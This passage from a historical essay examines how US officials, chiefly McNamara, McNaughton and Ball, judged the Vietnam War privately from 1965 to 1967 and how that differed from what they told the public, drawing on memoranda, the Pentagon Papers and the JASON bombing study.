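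The weights are one senior official's judgement of how much each reason for fighting mattered. They are not probabilities, so the first figure does not mean that McNaughton saw a 70 per cent chance of escaping defeat, and they do not describe how the government divided its money or troops. He gave no method for arriving at them, and another official might have produced a different list. The last figure is very small for an aim that officials mentioned so often in speeches, but it does not show that nobody in Washington cared about the South Vietnamese.

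Drafts from this office call for some caution. Basha i Novosejt, in *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* (2019), a later chapter of her book, cites Ellsberg, who was McNaughton's special assistant at the time. He explained that people there marked papers as drafts because others might see or leak them, and that they wrote talking points even for ideas they thought terrible. The weights still fit the rest of the record. The Pentagon historians found the word "humiliation", or something like it, in countless memoranda of that spring and summer, and thought McNaughton had merely put the point most starkly.

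McNaughton wrote that the situation was "bad and deteriorating" and that efforts inside South Vietnam would probably fail to prevent a collapse. He described a "trilemma" in which the government had rejected all three remedies: bombing heavy enough to break Hanoi's will, large troop deployments, and a negotiated exit. His draft recommended some of each, with combat troops for the highlands, a slower bombing campaign and quiet talks. If South Vietnam fell anyway, he argued, the United States should emerge as a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and "gotten bloodied".

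He also planned what to tell the public. The bombing should appear relentless, and the possibility of pausing it should stay secret. If failure became certain, he suggested, officials could publicise the "uniqueness and congenital impossibility" of the South Vietnamese case, citing the terrain, the long borders and the mess the French had left, though they could have truthfully made most of those points in March.

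The closest public account of American aims is Johnson's speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April. He put South Vietnam's independence first, but he also argued that abandoning the country would shake other nations' confidence in American commitments. Johnson therefore disclosed the motive that McNaughton ranked highest, though he gave it a lower place. He did not tell his audience that the effort would probably fail without much larger forces.

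### The April directive and McCone's warning

Johnson had already approved some of those forces. On 1 April he agreed to send up to 20,000 more support troops and two more Marine battalions, and to change the mission of all the Marines in Vietnam "to permit their more active use". Marines could now pursue communist forces away from their bases, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *President Johnson Approves an Expansion of the Marines' Mission*. The Joint Chiefs had written to McNamara that the kind of action they envisaged would "open a new phase of combat", in a paper the State Department published as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

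McGeorge Bundy recorded the decisions on 6 April in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 328* (1965), usually called NSAM 328. According to paragraph 11, the President wanted officials to avoid "premature publicity" about the troops and the new mission "by all possible precautions", and to act in ways that would "minimize any appearance of sudden changes in policy". He wanted people to see the moves as "gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy". Only McNamara, after consulting Rusk, could approve a public statement.

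Ordinary military secrecy could explain the delay in announcing these troop movements, but not the instruction about how people should understand them. The same document changed the Marines' mission, which had been to guard a base. On the day he made the decision, Johnson told a press conference that he knew of "no far-reaching strategy" that anyone was suggesting. Two months later, on 8 June, a State Department spokesman let slip that American troops could now fight alongside the South Vietnamese. The White House responded the next day that the mission had not changed "in recent days or weeks", which was literally defensible because the change was nine weeks old. It added that the President had given Westmoreland no such order at any time, a claim that is hard to reconcile with paragraph 7 of NSAM 328. Officials' statements about the Marines came closer to deliberate falsehood than anything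 else they said in 1965.

McCone, the head of the CIA, also criticised the April decision, but he wanted much heavier bombing. On 2 April he warned Johnson's senior advisers that ground troops would get stuck in a jungle war they could not win and could hardly leave, unless the bombing became heavy enough to do North Vietnam real damage. He was right about the ground war, but according to Basha i Novosejt he had been censoring CIA reports that doubted whether any bombing programme would work. He resigned that month, in anger by the same account, and did not make his warning public.

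Those analysts were even more doubtful. The Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Remember, We're in this Together* summarises a CIA memorandum of 30 April, which warned that the war-weary South Vietnamese might leave most of the fighting to the Americans. Officials in Saigon were also still editing bad news. According to a CIA history posted by The Black Vault, a collection of declassified records, the ambassador deleted the worst parts of a gloomy assessment that spring before cabling it to Washington, but this time the CIA's station sent its headquarters the full text.

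### Ball, McNamara and the July decision

After a lull that revived some hopes, the Viet Cong destroyed several South Vietnamese battalions in May and June, and on 12 June the government in Saigon fell. Westmoreland asked for enough troops to bring the total to 44 American and allied battalions. The Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces* treats the decision that followed as the real threshold and finds that the main participants knew they were entering a long land war in Asia.

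George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, tried to stop the escalation. "No one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong," he wrote on 1 July 1965, however many hundreds of thousands of foreign troops the United States sent. Once Americans began to die in large numbers, the process would be "well-nigh irreversible", and then "humiliation would be more likely than the achievement of our objectives". Ball (1965), in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, urged the government to accept short-term damage, which he believed his colleagues greatly exaggerated. He proposed capping American forces at 72,000, sharply restricting their combat role, and negotiating a coalition government that would include the Viet Cong's political organisation.

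In a companion paper, *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam* (available from Teaching American History), Ball described how a withdrawal might go. Washington would tell Saigon that it could not maintain even its present level of help. The South Vietnamese government would then either declare that it could manage alone or give way to one prepared to deal with the Viet Cong. Ball, the best-known dissenter of 1965, was the only one of Johnson's principal advisers to argue for withdrawal. Despite his private advice, he stayed in office and defended the war in a public address at Northwestern University in January 1966.

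McNamara agreed with more of Ball's diagnosis than his own recommendations suggest. In an early July version of his advice, he wrote that the Viet Cong "are winning now", that the tide might not turn for a year or more, and that the war was "one of attrition and will be a long one" (McNamara 1965, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*). He expected that troops, once committed, could not in practice be withdrawn, but he still asked for all 44 battalions. Johnson and his closest advisers discussed the rival papers on 2 July, and Johnson sent McNamara back to Vietnam before deciding (Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*). Before the trip, McNaughton estimated that even with 200,000 to 400,000 American troops, the chance of winning by 1968 was only fifty-fifty.

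McNamara's final version of 20 July was more hopeful. He wrote that the situation was "worse than a year ago (when it was worse than a year before that)", but that his programme, if the government carried it out with vigour, stood "a good chance of achieving an acceptable outcome within a reasonable time". According to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*, he wanted about 175,000 men in 1965, with perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966 and possibly others after that. He said American deaths might reach 500 a month by the end of 1965, and warned that success against the larger enemy units "could merely drive the VC back into the trees", where American troops and aircraft would be of limited value.

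In the chapter reprinted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, the Pentagon historians remarked that McNamara never again made such an optimistic statement about Vietnam while Secretary of Defense, "except in public". They did not know why he had softened his earlier bombing proposals, but wondered whether he had learned that Johnson would not accept them. It is also unclear whether the hopeful ending was his opinion after a week in Vietnam or the tone he thought a recommendation needed.

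Johnson announced the decision at a press conference on 28 July. He said he was raising American strength from 75,000 to 125,000, and that Westmoreland would need more men later and would get them. He also told the country that "this is really war". Listeners therefore had fair warning of a bigger conflict, but Johnson left out the figures of 175,000 and a further 100,000. When a reporter asked whether the new forces meant a change from relying mainly on the South Vietnamese for offensive operations, he answered that they did not imply "any change in policy whatever". That was false, and Johnson had McNamara's memorandum, which proposed that American and allied units seek out the enemy's main forces and destroy them.

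Johnson also refused the tax increase and the call-up of reserves that McNamara had recommended. McNamara then helped him hide the war's costs, as he had been doing since the winter. Basha i Novosejt shows that McNamara budgeted each fiscal year as if the war would end by 30 June, and supplied the troops from existing stocks and ordinary operating funds. He admitted to the Senate Armed Services Committee that this assumption was "somewhat arbitrary". The committee's chairman, despite misgivings about the war, was determined to give the services whatever they needed.

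### Two readings of the same interviews

Ball's evidence included the RAND Corporation's morale study, which he drew on when he wrote that the Viet Cong "are deeply committed". RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, had been interviewing Viet Cong prisoners and defectors since 1964 to learn why they fought. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, who ran the first interviews, described committed men who saw themselves as finishing the struggle against French rule.

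Leon Gouré, who took over RAND's work on the project around the end of 1964, reached almost the opposite conclusion. He reported that bombing and artillery were wearing down the insurgents' morale, and that villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for drawing the fire. His findings pleased officials who were looking for signs that the air war was working, and he briefed many of them. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, later read the interviews and found little evidence in them that bombing would break the Viet Cong.

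The interviews allowed both readings because a fighter could hate the bombing, describe its effects in detail and have no thought of giving up. Gouré treated the hardship as a sign of approaching collapse. He should have been more careful, because the interviewees were defectors and prisoners. Defectors have already lost their commitment, and a prisoner might tell his captors what he thinks they want to hear. Both make an enemy look weaker than he is, so evidence of strong commitment from this group deserved more weight than evidence of low morale.

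### November 1965

In November North Vietnamese regulars fought a large American force for the first time, in the Ia Drang valley of the central highlands. According to HistoryNet, 234 Americans died in four days, compared with about 1,100 in the whole war until then. McNamara flew to Saigon at the end of the month and sent Johnson another memorandum on the 30th.

McNamara's forecast had become much worse. The Saigon government was "surviving, but not acquiring wide support", and he expected the enemy to grow from 110 battalions or their equivalent to more than 150 by the end of 1966. American deaths could reach 1,000 a month, and even then success would not be guaranteed (figures from a summary in *This Day In History*). In October 1966 he wrote that he had put the odds at "about even" on a military stand-off in early 1967, with much heavier fighting and pacification still stalled (McNamara,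 in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). In the report he set out two courses, a compromise settlement with few further commitments or a continued push for a military solution, and backed more troops together with a pause in the bombing. By the end of 1965 the plan was for 400,000 men in 1966 and possibly 200,000 more in 1967.

As he left Saigon on 29 November, McNamara told reporters that the United States had "stopped losing the war" and that it would be a long one. Both statements agree with what he wrote the next day, when he gave even odds of a stand-off, because a stand-off is not a loss and he had not promised reporters victory. But he told the public only the more welcome part of his forecast, leaving out the odds and the expected deaths, which would have made his remarks sound like a warning.

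In early December Rusk and McNamara privately told a few members of Congress more and asked for their views on a bombing pause. The White House's *Memorandum to the President* (1965) records some of the replies. Senator John Sparkman said he would favour a pause if it had even a 5 per cent chance of opening the way to negotiations. Johnson stopped the bombing at Christmas and resumed it at the end of January. Basha i Novosejt found that McNamara had by then considered resigning.

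### A name for the distrust

The phrase "credibility gap" spread during the same months. It played on "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that Kennedy had campaigned on. Senator Kenneth Keating had used the phrase in December 1962 about policy towards Cuba. The New York Herald Tribune applied it to Johnson's conduct of the war in the spring of 1965, as the Marines landed and the government insisted that nothing important had changed. That December, Murrey Marder of the Washington Post used it for wider doubt about the administration's statements. Fulbright, who could not get straight answers about the war, popularised it in 1966.

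Reporters did not have the memoranda, but they could see troops arriving with missions that nobody had announced. In February 1965 James Reston of the New York Times was already writing of an "undeclared and unexplained war". Johnson's shifting reasons for sending troops to the Dominican Republic that April added to the suspicion. People mostly distrusted what the government said about its actions, which they could check against events. They had no comparable way to check officials' private forecasts, which differed most from what officials said in public.

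### Why doubters advised escalation

Several of these men recommended a larger war while doubting that it would succeed. The usual explanation is that they feared defeat more than stalemate, and there is good evidence that they feared defeat. McNaughton gave avoiding humiliation more than twice the weight of his other aims combined. Rusk wrote on 1 July that if other countries ceased to trust American commitments, the result would be "our ruin" and almost certainly a catastrophic war. Early in 1965 Johnson said he did not think "anything will be as bad as losing" and added, "I don't see any way of winning".

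These priorities can justify fighting even at long odds. If a settlement in July 1965 meant certain defeat, and escalation had the even chance of success that McNaughton gave it, escalation was the better bet unless a later defeat would do more than twice as much damage as an early one. This counts every result short of a win as defeat and ignores the harm done by the fighting itself. Ball thought that a later defeat would do far more damage than an early one, and that the odds were worse than even. He and the others agreed that humiliation was bad and that escalation would be hard to reverse. McNamara expected troops to be impossible to remove, and McNaughton noted that a ground war had "no obvious circuit-breakers". They disagreed about the damage from leaving early, which Ball thought would be modest and Rusk thought would be ruinous.

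The second half of the explanation fits July badly. According to *Phase I in the Build-Up*, the consensus then was that the United States would neither leave nor "settle for a stalemate", and officials saw the choice as winning or losing South Vietnam. Some were more hopeful than the gloomiest papers suggest. Basha i Novosejt argues that McNamara had little faith in the military value of each increase but believed that negotiations would follow and keep the war short. If so, he didn't expect a long stalemate and wasn't choosing one over defeat.

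By 30 November he thought one was at least as likely as not, and he still recommended the troops. That memorandum is the best evidence for the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence about his colleagues. It may also partly reflect his view that the White House and the State Department should set strategy and that his job was to carry it out.

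## 1966–1967: McNamara's memoranda and his public statements

On 8 April 1966 McNamara told McNaughton that he wanted to order the American troops out of Vietnam "so bad that I can hardly stand it". McNaughton recorded the remark in his diary and noted that it came in an unguarded moment. Four months earlier, McNamara had backed the plan to send 400,000 troops. Philip and William Taubman used the diary in their biography *McNamara at War* (2025), along with letters from Jacqueline Kennedy which show that McNamara had told her he was against the war while he was running it. In Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara’s double life* (2025), Philip Taubman says that McNamara promoted the war in the administration's inner councils and opposed it among friends.

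McNaughton's surviving diary runs from 1 January 1966 to 22 April 1967, according to *Chapter VI* (2011), part of an online life of McNaughton, so it stops before the most important papers of 1967. His son believes that a later volume was lost in the plane crash that killed McNaughton. Benjamin Harrison and Christopher Mosher published an article about the diary in 2011, which the historian Walter Hixson reviewed, although Bunk's *The War Hawk Who Wasn’t* presents the diary as newly discovered. The diary is unusually good evidence of what McNamara said in private, because McNaughton was writing for himself and was not trying to promote a policy. But it also records moods, and a wish to bring the troops home should not be read as a prediction about the war.

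An entry for 11 February 1966 suggests that McNamara's memory was unreliable even for recent events. He complained that there was "not a piece of paper" showing when the United States had moved from advising the South Vietnamese to fighting. NSAM 328, which had changed the Marines' mission ten months earlier, came close to being such a document. He may have forgotten it, or he may have thought its vague phrase about "more active use" did not amount to a decision.

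By the spring he had concluded that the United States was "on a losing wicket in Vietnam", according to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, another chapter of Basha i Novosejt's book. He called the bombing a "side show of minor military importance". In March he had nevertheless recommended attacks on seven of the nine fuel depots that the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit. He then urged Johnson to wait while a Canadian diplomat explored the chance of talks in Hanoi. When Johnson decided on the strikes in June, McNamara told the National Security Council that no senior military leader recommended anything else. He shared some of his doubts with Johnson privately, telling him on the telephone that the war scared him and that the enemy could keep going "almost indefinitely".

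### The scientists' study of the bombing

The aircraft struck the fuel depots on 29 June. By 1 August they had destroyed 70 per cent of North Vietnam's large storage tanks but only 7 per cent of its dispersed storage, according to the chronology in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, one of the narrative studies in the Pentagon Papers. In September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported jointly that they could find no fuel shortage.

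On 29 August 1966, McNamara received four reports on the war from JASON, a group of leading scientists who advised the Pentagon through the Institute for Defense Analyses. The scientists had reviewed the agencies' existing intelligence on the bombing and were surprised by how much the agencies agreed. They concluded that, as of July, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South at the current level.

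The scientists reasoned that most of the weapons North Vietnam sent south came from the Soviet Union and China, so destroying North Vietnamese factories did not cut off the source. The narrowest part of the supply route was not in North Vietnam either. The economy was so simple that air attacks could directly affect only a small part of the population, and foreign aid had more than made up for the damage. Mining the harbours and widening the list of targets would make the war harder for Hanoi but would not change any of this. The scientists accepted that there must be a limit to what North Vietnam could sustain under bombing, but they could find no basis for saying where it lay or that Hanoi was near it.

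The scientists, who had explained why the bombing failed, recommended replacing it with a barrier of sensors, mines and fences across the infiltration routes. McNamara liked the idea, and the Army had already begun work on something similar. The Joint Chiefs thought a barrier would take seven or eight divisions. American forces eventually built only part of the barrier, and it had little effect on the war.

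Others in the government disputed their conclusions. Colonel Robert Ginsburgh of the National Security Council staff wrote a critique for Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy as national security adviser, and in October the Joint Staff produced its own evaluation of the air war. The Defense Intelligence Agency was inclined to accept the evaluation but in effect admitted that the case for bombing went beyond what anyone could show. Its note, quoted in the State Department's *Manila Conference; Debates Over Pacification and Stabilization of the War*, warned that a reader unwilling to leave "the relatively confined area of solid intelligence evidence" might object.

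### The memorandum of 14 October 1966

McNamara spent 10 to 13 October in Vietnam and reported to Johnson the next day. He began by saying he was "a little less pessimistic" than a year earlier in one respect, because American forces had done better than he expected and had thwarted any military victory the Viet Cong might have had in mind.

McNamara saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". Enemy morale had not broken, he wrote, and the other side had switched to "a strategy of attriting our national will", keeping the Americans busy and waiting for them to tire. He thought the number of enemy dead was the one thing "demonstrably going for us".

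McNamara wrote that pacification had "if anything gone backward". Compared with two or four years before, the guerrilla forces were larger, attacks were more frequent, more roads and railways had closed, and the government controlled little, if any, more of the population. The enemy "almost completely controls the night", and no place was fully secure, not even Saigon. He attributed the failure to villagers' expectation that the government's troops would leave and the Viet Cong would stay, which made cooperating with the government dangerous. Government troops had almost nowhere cleared an area and stayed long enough for officials to sleep safely in the hamlets. He thought American soldiers could not do this for the South Vietnamese, because everyone knew the Americans would eventually go home. He put the odds of reviving the programme at less than even.

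McNamara told Johnson that attack sorties over North Vietnam had risen from about 4,000 a month at the end of 1965 to 12,000. He said the roads through North Vietnam and Laos would still meet the communists' needs if their capacity fell by a third and the fighting in the South doubled, so the last 1,000 sorties a month, and probably the last 5,000, made no significant difference to the war. He estimated that each 1,000 sorties cost $20 million, with four men and aircraft lost. At that rate, the last 5,000 cost about $100 million a month. But he recommended only that the bombing should not increase, with a possible halt later to encourage talks. He attached extracts from the JASON study and the intelligence reports.

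McNamara also proposed adding no more than 70,000 troops in 1967 and stopping at a total of 470,000. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, had asked for 570,000. (The Pentagon historians' chronology gives the proposed increase as 40,000, but the memorandum says 70,000.) McNamara argued that even far more than 470,000 men would not kill enough of the enemy to break their morale "so long as they think they can wait us out". He thought waiting would look less attractive if the Americans settled at a level they could visibly maintain for years. He told Johnson that the war probably would not end satisfactorily within two years, and that the answer lay in "girding, openly, for a longer war".

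The Joint Chiefs disagreed with almost every recommendation and asked for a "sharp knock" against the North. Carver, who had helped draft the 1963 estimate and now handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, agreed with McNamara about the bombing but wanted to close the port of Haiphong. Ginsburgh found the memorandum "exceedingly and excessively pessimistic". Robert Komer, the President's special assistant for pacification, sent McNamara a "rather more hopeful estimate". He admitted in *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Komer) to Secretary of Defense McNamara* that it was less a view of what would happen than of what "reasonably can and should happen". On 11 November Johnson sided with McNamara on troop numbers, at least for that winter, approving the modest increase and a levelling-off of the bombing.

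The memorandum complicates the idea that McNamara led a double life. In mid-1965 he had pressed for escalation inside the administration, but by October 1966 he was telling Johnson in writing much of what he told his friends. He still held back the conclusion he had blurted out to McNaughton in April, and he never advised Johnson simply to bring the troops home.

### What he told reporters

Daniel Ellsberg, who had been working for the American mission in Saigon, flew back to Washington with McNamara's party that October. In a memoir published more than three decades later, he recalled McNamara arguing on the plane that things must be getting worse, because the United States had sent over 100,000 more men in a year without any improvement. After they landed, by Ellsberg's account, McNamara told waiting reporters that he was encouraged and that there was great progress in every part of the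 war.

Ellsberg by then had publicly opposed the war for most of his adult life, and the story rests on his memory of a conversation on an aeroplane. His account of McNamara's private view is easy to believe, because McNamara wrote much the same thing to Johnson that week, when he judged that in the struggle for the people's support the Americans were no better off and "if anything worse off". His account of what McNamara said in public is less secure. Basha i Novosejt confirms that McNamara "spoke glowingly of operations in Vietnam" when he came back, but that is narrower than praising every part of the war. If McNamara claimed progress in everything, he was telling reporters something he knew to be untrue about pacification, but if he praised only the military operations, he was repeating the one encouraging part of his memorandum.

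His news conference three weeks later was of the second kind. On 5 November McNamara flew to Johnson's ranch in Texas, discussed the defence budget with him and then spoke to reporters on the front lawn. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises what he told them.

| Subject | McNamara to Johnson, 14 October | McNamara to reporters, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| A communist military victory | "Thwarted" by American deployments | "Beyond their grasp" |
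| Troop numbers | Should level off, because many more men would not break the enemy's morale | Would grow much less in 1967 than in 1966, with lower draft calls |
| Bombing | Extra sorties no longer affected the war significantly | Would follow the same "trend towards stabilization" |
| Pacification | "Thoroughly stalled" | Would get more South Vietnamese troops, because the military situation had improved |
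| End of the war | No satisfactory end likely within two years | No forecast in the State Department's summary |

Nothing in the right-hand column is false. The first row has almost the same sentence in both columns. McNamara had also told Johnson that the army's success made it possible to move South Vietnamese troops to pacification, so he was sincere even in giving that explanation publicly. His forecast about troops also proved correct. By Clemson's year-end totals, American troop strength grew by 201,000 in 1966 and by 101,000 in 1967, although the second figure was well above the 70,000 he had proposed.

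The reporters could nevertheless hardly have avoided concluding, wrongly, that the United States needed less effort because it was succeeding. Three days before the congressional elections, McNamara announced a smaller build-up, fewer men drafted and lower bomb production, and said that the enemy could no longer win. But he had told Johnson that the United States should stop adding effort because more of it would not succeed. His public statement was true but selective, and especially effective because he described the policy accurately while leaving out the reasoning that would have alarmed people. He also left out the long war for which he had wanted the country to prepare openly.

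That same month McNamara privately told a group of Harvard professors that he did not know of "a single square mile of Vietnam that has been pacified", according to notes by Graham Allison, then a graduate student, which Bunk quotes. The notes are Allison's record of his words, but the remark agrees closely with McNamara's statement to Johnson that full security existed nowhere. McNamara's private view of pacification was therefore the same in October and November, but he did not express it when he spoke on the lawn in Texas. The public could first read the October memorandum on 3 July 1971, when The New York Times printed it in *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study* (1971).

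### The arithmetic of attrition

In October 1966, McNamara thought that only the killing of enemy troops was going well. Allowing for some exaggeration in the reports, he estimated that the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year, or about 1,150 a week. Whether attrition works also depends on how many men the enemy gains. If an army replaces all its losses, the killing can continue at the same rate indefinitely without making the army smaller.

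The official count of enemy forces was 287,000 in the spring of 1967. If that force lost 60,000 men a year and replaced none of them, it would disappear in just under five years. With 30,000 replacements a year it would last nearly ten years, and with 50,000 almost twenty-nine. With 60,000 it would never shrink. McNamara told Johnson that the enemy could "more than replace" its losses by recruiting in the South and sending men from the North, so he believed that the army the Americans were trying to wear down was growing.

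Besides its dead, the enemy lost prisoners, men too badly wounded to return, and defectors, who numbered about 400 a week in 1966, or some 21,000 over a year. These losses raised the number of replacements it needed, but McNamara knew about the defectors when he judged that the enemy could find enough men.

General Westmoreland, who told his superiors that "in the final analysis" they were fighting a war of attrition, said that in March 1967 the Americans had reached the "cross-over point", where the enemy lost more men each month than he could recruit or infiltrate. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (McNamara, 1967) contains the figures behind the claim, though its first page carries a warning that nobody had checked the data. Enemy deaths had reached 1,500 to 2,000 a week, compared with about 425 American and South Vietnamese deaths. Defections had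 been running at more than 1,000 a week until late April. If these rates had continued, the enemy would have lost at least 130,000 people a year to death and defection, so Westmoreland's claim was not absurd.

But enemy forces only begin to shrink at the cross-over point. Westmoreland said the war could last five years with the forces he had, three with another 100,000 men and two with another 200,000. If, for illustration, the enemy would give up once its forces had shrunk by half from 287,000, its losses would have to exceed its gains by about 29,000 a year to end the war in five years, and by about 72,000 a year to end it in two. His estimates therefore assumed that extra American soldiers would greatly increase the rate at which the enemy lost men.

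McNamara's own analysts thought more American troops would not wear the enemy down. The Systems Analysis office studied reports of firefights and found that communist troops started most of them. This meant they could control their own losses, within limits. If their losses climbed too high, they could avoid battle until they had replaced the men, and no number of American soldiers could force them to attack. McNamara made the same argument in his May draft. According to the State Department editors' summary, he did not expect new troops to make a significant difference, because the enemy controlled the pace of battle and North Vietnam could match any American build-up.

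The draft's figures partly support this argument. Small-scale enemy attacks in the first three months of 1967 ran at double the 1966 average, and larger attacks also increased. Enemy deaths rose during the months when the enemy chose to attack more often, so the enemy's own decisions probably caused part of the increase that Westmoreland credited to attrition. However, American troops sometimes trapped units that wanted to escape, and an army that avoids battle for long gives up ground and recruits. Still, the strategy could succeed only if Hanoi was unable or unwilling to keep its losses to a level it could sustain.

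Americans were dying at about 175 a week, or 9,100 a year. Enemy deaths were far higher, but McNamara thought the enemy was betting that the United States would tire first. If the war depended on endurance, the side with fewer deaths could still lose.

The calculation also depended on the figure of 287,000, which the CIA was disputing with MACV by mid-1967. If the true number was much higher, the enemy had more men to draw on and the cross-over point was further away.

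### The draft memorandum of 19 May 1967

Westmoreland and Sharp asked that spring for 200,000 more men, which would have brought the total in Vietnam to 670,000. Granting the request would have meant calling up the reserves, adding half a million people to the armed forces and spending about $10 billion more in the next fiscal year. McNamara responded with a draft presidential memorandum that McNaughton prepared, and a note on the file copy shows that Johnson saw it.

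McNamara called the request Course A. He thought it would create irresistible pressure to invade Laos, Cambodia and eventually North Vietnam, and that it "could lead to a major national disaster". Under Course B the United States would send no more than 30,000 men, move the bombing to the supply routes in the southern part of North Vietnam, and seek a settlement that gave members of the Viet Cong a place in South Vietnamese politics. He based much of his case on the generals' statements. Westmoreland had said that without the reinforcements he would not be in danger of defeat but would make slower progress, and Wheeler, by now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed.

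McNamara's May 1967 memorandum to Johnson was more careful than historians often suggest when they say he called the war unwinnable. He wrote that Course B assumed that "neither military defeat nor military victory is in the cards", whether or not Westmoreland got his reinforcements. He also thought that Course B would move things "toward a successful outcome in a few years". He reported that the large-unit war was "going well" and that there was a consensus that the Americans could no longer lose it militarily. The war against the Viet Cong in the villages was not going well, and he saw "rot in the fabric" of the government's side. In July 1965, McNaughton had given McNamara odds of 40 per cent for success in 1967 and 45 per cent for an inconclusive year. By the time he drafted the May 1967 paper, he clearly expected the year to be inconclusive.

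McNamara could find a successful outcome partly because he proposed to change what success meant. He wanted the United States to declare publicly that its only aim had always been to let the South Vietnamese choose their own future, that it had already offset the North's intervention, and that it would have "achieved success" after the South's elections in September. He acknowledged that by the time anyone could judge the policy, "the definition of 'success' will have been changed". He also admitted that American officials had at various times told Congress and the public of larger goals.

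If Johnson had followed the advice, the public statements would have been hard to call lies, because officials really had professed the narrower aim. But they would also have hidden from most listeners that the government had given up on its larger aims. McNamara suggested handling the shift in the bombing similarly, by waiting until it had become obvious and then explaining that the northern targets had been militarily important and had been destroyed. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote that the bombing had neither broken Hanoi's will nor reduced the flow of supplies to the South.

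Rostow told Johnson that the draft reacted against the Joint Chiefs and went "a bit too far". By then McNamara had been sending Johnson bleak memoranda for eighteen months, but in May he advised him for the first time to settle for less than victory and to bind the generals to a firm limit on troops.

The intelligence agencies did not all support McNamara. *The Air War in North Vietnam* summarises a CIA analysis from January that compared several ways of bombing the North. The CIA found an unrestricted campaign the most promising, though it probably would not bring Hanoi to negotiate by itself. It expected that confining the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam, as McNamara now wanted, would strengthen Hanoi's will, because the North Vietnamese would take it as proof that the Americans were tiring. By June the agency was more doubtful about all the options, and McNamara reported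 in another draft that it thought none of the bombing plans under discussion could weaken Hanoi's determination or cut supplies enough to affect the war in the South.

Johnson compromised. After McNamara visited Saigon in July, the administration settled on a ceiling of 525,000 troops, according to the Defense Department. That was 55,000 above the limit McNamara had proposed the previous October and 145,000 below what the generals had asked for.

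### The Senate hearings of August 1967

McNamara told the public and the government plainly different things about the bombing. He had for a time publicly supported Johnson's decision that spring to bomb more targets. But the campaign deeply distressed him in private, and colleagues at a meeting in February saw tears in his eyes and heard his voice falter as he condemned it.

In August 1967, McNamara narrowed the gap between his private views and his public statements. Senator John Stennis, who supported heavier bombing, held hearings on the air war that were unofficially meant to "get McNamara", a phrase Basha i Novosejt quotes. McNamara scoffed at the Joint Chiefs' case and denied that anyone could "win the war on the cheap by bombing". Two years earlier, before the same Senate committee, he had defended limits on the bombing mainly by pointing to the danger of a wider war. Now he argued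 that more bombing would not work, which was essentially what the JASON scientists had told him a year before and what he had told Johnson the previous October.

The testimony is the best evidence that McNamara could state his doubts openly while in office, and it counts against the view that he simply feigned optimism. But he disclosed only some of his doubts. He wanted to hold off the senators and generals who were pressing for a bigger air war, so candour about the bombing served the policy he preferred. The hearings did not require him to discuss the ground war, about which he had told Johnson in May that more troops would bring neither victory nor defeat. An attentive citizen could learn from McNamara that the bombing was not winning the war, but would have had to guess at his doubts about the ground war.

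The testimony did not settle the argument. The Pentagon historians titled their account of these weeks "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". Several times during 1967, Johnson restored targets that McNamara had removed from the Joint Chiefs' lists.

### The last memorandum

On 31 October 1967 McNamara told Johnson that the present course should end, and he put the advice in writing the next day. He asked for a complete halt to the bombing of North Vietnam, without waiting for a promise in return. Edward Drea's official history of the Defense Department describes what followed. Rolling Thunder Remembered (2017), a site that recounts the air war day by day, reprints the passage.

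This time McNamara was the hopeful one, predicting that the North Vietnamese would respond to a bombing halt by reducing their military activity or moving towards talks. A year earlier he had not been optimistic that they would answer peace overtures at all. Since then he had taken charge of secret contacts with Hanoi, which Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, conducted through two Frenchmen. McNamara called them the "most interesting" negotiation the government had ever had. Johnson doubted that Hanoi would reciprocate. He sent the memorandum to nine senior advisers, but only Nicholas Katzenbach, Ball's successor at the State Department, supported a halt, and he had reservations. Clifford thought that an unconditional halt would persuade Hanoi that the Americans were tiring. Officials who were right to be pessimistic about the war were not necessarily better at predicting how the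 alternatives would turn out.

On the same day, 1 November, the government briefed a group of elder statesmen whom officials called the Wise Men. Johnson wanted their opinion on the whole conduct of the war. *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (Rostow, 1967) gives the questions prepared for them, which included whether to stop the bombing unilaterally "and just see what happens", and whether to get out of Vietnam altogether. McNamara told the group that perhaps his and Rusk's efforts since 1961 had been a failure. He read them part of a CIA estimate that the bombing did not cut the enemy's supplies enough to hamper operations. He did not tell them that he had proposed a bombing halt to the President that day.

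The next day the Wise Men met again, and McNamara kept quiet once more. They unanimously advised Johnson to moderate the bombing but not to end it. McNamara later criticised their advice as conventional, though he had withheld the strongest argument against it, that he, the Secretary of Defense, no longer believed in the policy. His silence there is more striking than his reticence with the press, because these were trusted men at a secret meeting and he could not have been worried about encouraging Hanoi or alarming the voters. He may have felt that the memorandum belonged to Johnson, who had not yet shown it to them.

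Johnson never formally answered the memorandum. On 29 November he announced that McNamara would leave to become president of the World Bank (Vietnam War Commemoration, *Robert S. McNamara Announces He Will Resign as Secretary of Defense*). By then the administration was well into its autumn campaign to persuade the public that the war was going better. McNamara stayed until the end of February 1968 without publicly breaking with the administration. He wrote in his memoir that he did not know "whether I quit or was fired".

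## Mid-1967 to March 1968: the count of enemy forces, the optimism campaign and Tet

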